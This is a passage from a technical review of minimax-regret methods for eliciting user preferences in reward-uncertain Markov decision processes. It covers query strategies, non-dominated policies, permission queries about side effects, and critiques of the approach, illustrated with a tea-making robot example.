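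Step 1 is a linear program over occupancy frequencies. Step 2 is much harder because it has to find a reward function and a rival policy together, with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Regan and Boutilier also tried an easier version that lets these variables take fractional values. The resulting minimax regret was off by well under 10% on average. But the easier version can miss the worst case, so the regret it computes may be too low and no longer guarantees anything.

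To reduce regret, the agent asks bound questions of the form "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the two limits. Regan and Boutilier note that one can turn a bound question into a standard gamble, so the user doesn't have to think in numbers. They compared two rules for choosing which reward to ask about:

- *Halve the largest gap*: ask about the reward with the widest range.
- *Current solution*: multiply each range by how often the current policy, or its worst-case rival, takes that action in that state, and ask about the reward with the largest product.

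The current-solution rule skips rewards that neither policy would ever collect, because learning them can't reduce regret. But the agent still asks about midpoints, so in the tea example it would start with the 50% question. If every u is equally likely, repeated halving needs two questions on average to bring regret to zero, while the 80% question alone is enough.

Regan and Boutilier tested both rules on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each. With the current-solution rule, the agent found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions and brought maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100, on average. The combined width of the reward ranges was still 67.8% of its initial value at the end, so an agent can prove that it has the best policy without knowing most of what the user likes. Halving the largest gap cut the combined width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

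Another simulation involved a system that divides computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the rewards. The servers would answer the questions in this application, but few people would answer 100 lottery questions for a benefit as small as better tea. The simulations also assumed that every answer was correct.

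People may also confuse the reward for a step with the rewards they expect to follow it. Regan and Boutilier mention this problem but don't solve it.

### Policies that are best for someone

Computing minimax regret is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) speeds it up by listing in advance every policy that is optimal for at least one reward function in R. The worst-case rival is always one of these non-dominated policies, so step 2 becomes a small linear program for each policy on the list.

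In the tea example, the list starts with both shelves, and the bottom shelf drops out if the user says that u is below 0.8. The list can be very long in larger problems. The averages are for MDPs with 64 states.

| Unknown reward parameters | Non-dominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states matters far less. When rewards depended on only two attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies from about 3 to 11. Regan and Boutilier's *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* exploits this kind of structure by developing questions for rewards that are sums of separate parts.

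The agent can also use a partial list of policies. If the best policy on the list is never more than ε worse than the best policy overall, the maximum regret of the agent's choice is at most 2ε above the minimum. With 256 states and six reward parameters, 500 policies were enough to bring the relative error in minimax regret below 2%.

In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011), the agent updates the list while it waits for each answer. It removes policies that the answers have ruled out, which makes room for better ones, and it tracks ε. The agent can then add ε to its estimate of regret, which restores the guarantee.

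They tested this on a model of a system that guides people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The system can give a prompt or call a caregiver, and it has to learn how a caregiver weighs progress against delay and intrusive prompts. With 12 reward parameters, finding the optimal policy took about 60 simulated answers, but cutting the bound on regret to 20% of its starting value took only about 12. With a fixed list, reaching 20% took almost 35 answers, and the bound stopped falling at about 18%.

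### Asking permission for side effects

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent uses regret to decide which permissions to ask for. It knows its task and the full MDP, but not which features of its surroundings the user would mind it changing. It labels each feature as free (it may change it), locked (it must not change it) or unknown, and treats unknown features as locked until the user says otherwise.

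The agent first works out which policy would be best for each combination of locked and free features. It needs to ask only about unknown features that at least one of these policies would change. In the worst case, this requires solving a linear program for every subset of those features. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, which may help explain why the method ran out of time in Mechergui and Sreedharan's comparison.

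The agent may interrupt the user once, to ask about k features. The regret of a question, rather than of a policy, is how much better the agent could have done by asking about a different set of k features, in the worst case over what the user would permit.

Suppose a robot already has a safe route to the living room. Crossing the carpet would save 10 seconds, opening a door would save 6, and opening the door and moving a box would save 8.

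| Ask about | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Only the door is free | 6 |
| Door | Only the carpet is free | 10 |
| Carpet and door | The door and the box are free | 2 |
| Carpet and box | The door and the box are free | 8 |
| Door and box | Only the carpet is free | 10 |

The robot should ask about the carpet if it can ask about only one feature, and about the carpet and the door if it can ask about two. Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the question with the smallest maximum regret without checking every possible question. If a question does badly in some worst case, the algorithm can rule out any other question that covers no more of the features that matter in that case.

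In 1,500 simulated trials on a 6 by 6 grid with ten carpets, the algorithm's advantage over a greedy method was greatest when it had many relevant features to choose from. The main measure was maximum regret, which the algorithm minimizes by design, but the algorithm also did better on expected regret, except when the simulated user was very likely or very unlikely to give permission.

If the agent's model is correct and the user answers truthfully, the agent never changes a feature without permission, whichever question it asks. Approximations in choosing the question can therefore make the answer less useful without making the agent's behavior unsafe.

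When outcomes are uncertain, this protection is as strict as Expectation Alignment's ban on forbidden states. A tea robot without permission to break the teapot has to make plain tea for everyone, and a user with u = 0.1 loses 0.7.

The 2018 method assumes that the agent already has a safe policy and wants a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), the agent starts without one and asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Suppose the agent has two routes to its goal. Both require opening a door, but one also crosses a carpet and the other also requires moving a box. If the user forbids opening the door, or forbids both crossing the carpet and moving the box, no safe policy exists and the agent can stop asking. It can also stop once it learns that the user allows everything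 one route requires.

Their algorithm favors asking about features that could help show either that a permitted route exists or that none does. If the door is free with probability 0.5 and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each, asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average. Checking the route most likely to be free, starting with its feature most likely to be free, takes 2.24. These calculations need a probability for each feature, so the method still depends on a prior.

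When outcomes are uncertain, Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting how often the agent may visit an unsafe state rather than forbidding such visits. Someone still has to set the limit, and a user's yes-or-no answer doesn't show what it should be.

### Is minimax regret too cautious?

Minimax regret does not depend on how likely each possibility is. If only one user in a thousand has u above 0.8, the 80% question is worth at most 0.0002 on average, but maximum regret is still 0.2. A robot that used only regret to decide would therefore ask all thousand users, even though asking would help only one of them.

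Defenders of the method can reply that minimax regret is much less cautious than maximin, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. Suppose the gripper is so worn that trying the top shelf succeeds only one time in ten. Maximin still chooses the top shelf, because its value of 0.1 is more than the 0 that plain tea might be worth. But the top shelf has a maximum regret of 0.9 and plain tea only 0.1, so minimax regret ranks plain tea above the top shelf. Regan and Boutilier found that minimax regret policies also did much better than maximin policies under the true rewards.

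A regret-based robot also becomes less cautious as the user answers questions, because each answer rules out possibilities. If it allows for every u from 0 to 1, it would ask, whereas a Bayesian robot whose prior wrongly rules out values of u above 0.8 would not. But if the designer sets the upper limit at 0.8, the regret-based robot doesn't ask either.

Another objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the robot's choice even if the robot doesn't choose the new option. Suppose the top shelf works 45% of the time. The robot makes plain tea, because its maximum regret is 0.45 and the top shelf's is 0.55. Then someone buys coffee, which is worth 0.9 × (1 − u) to this user. Plain tea now has a maximum regret of 0.9 and coffee has 1, while the top shelf stays at 0.55, so the robot switches to the top shelf. A robot that maximized expected utility might switch to coffee,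 but it would never switch from plain tea to the top shelf. Regan and Boutilier note that Savage, who first suggested minimax regret, didn't endorse it.

Using both methods may be best. A rough prior can help the robot choose questions that are likely to matter, and maximum regret can show how much it might lose if the prior is wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) keeps the Bayesian approach but uses a flat prior for the features whose importance is unclear and a narrow one for the rest. The robot then asks the question that should reveal most about how much each feature matters. If it puts a feature in the wrong group, it will probably learn little about that feature.

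### When the answers or the odds are wrong

A wrong answer can make the guarantee false. If a user with u = 0.9 mistakenly chooses the 80% gamble, the robot concludes that the top shelf has no regret, although this user loses 0.1. Later answers can't restore a value of u that an earlier one ruled out, whereas a Bayesian robot that expects mistakes only lowers the probability of that value. Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to future work.

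Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, allow each answer to be off by a margin δ. With a margin of 0.05, the robot infers only that u is at most 0.85 if the user chooses the 80% gamble, and at least 0.75 if they choose plain tea. The better shelf then has a maximum regret of 0.05 instead of 0. But the margin may have to be much larger. In a 2007 experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, two ways of asking about the same health state gave median utilities as much as 0.23 apart. With a margin of 0.23, neither answer to the 80% question would bring the maximum regret of an unmixed choice below 0.2.

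Zilberstein and colleagues applied their method to the allocation of donor hearts. To avoid confusing means with ends, they asked people to compare overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant, rather than choose which patient should get a heart. After about 40 questions per person, they combined the answers into a single utility function and used it to optimize the allocation policy. Measured by that function, the current US policy achieves 66% of what was possible with hindsight, and their policy achieves 95%.

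Their method tries to learn the utility function itself, so that it can be reused when the available policies change. A low regret can't be reused this way. Once a user has chosen the 80% gamble, the top shelf's maximum regret is 0. But if the gripper wears down and succeeds only 60% of the time, the top shelf's maximum regret returns to 0.2, because u could still be as high as 0.8.

Zilberstein and colleagues assume that utility is a weighted sum of the results, so their questions don't measure attitudes to risk. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) uses a later version of prospect theory, which allows for distorted probabilities. Both methods choose questions using the analytic center, a point well inside the set of remaining candidates, so that either answer is likely to remove a large part of the set. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization*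 (2025) deals with options that have many attributes and lets users skip questions or stop early.

None of this helps if the robot has the wrong odds. Suppose it knows that u is exactly 0.65, but only that the top shelf works between 50% and 80% of the time. Each shelf then has a maximum regret of 0.15, and no question about the user's tastes can lower it. The robot would do better to practice with an empty tin to learn how often the top shelf works. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) and *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) apply minimax regret to planning with several possible MDPs, which in the second paper can differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that minimizing regret is both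 NP-hard and coNP-hard when transitions are uncertain, even if each uncertain action has only two possible results.
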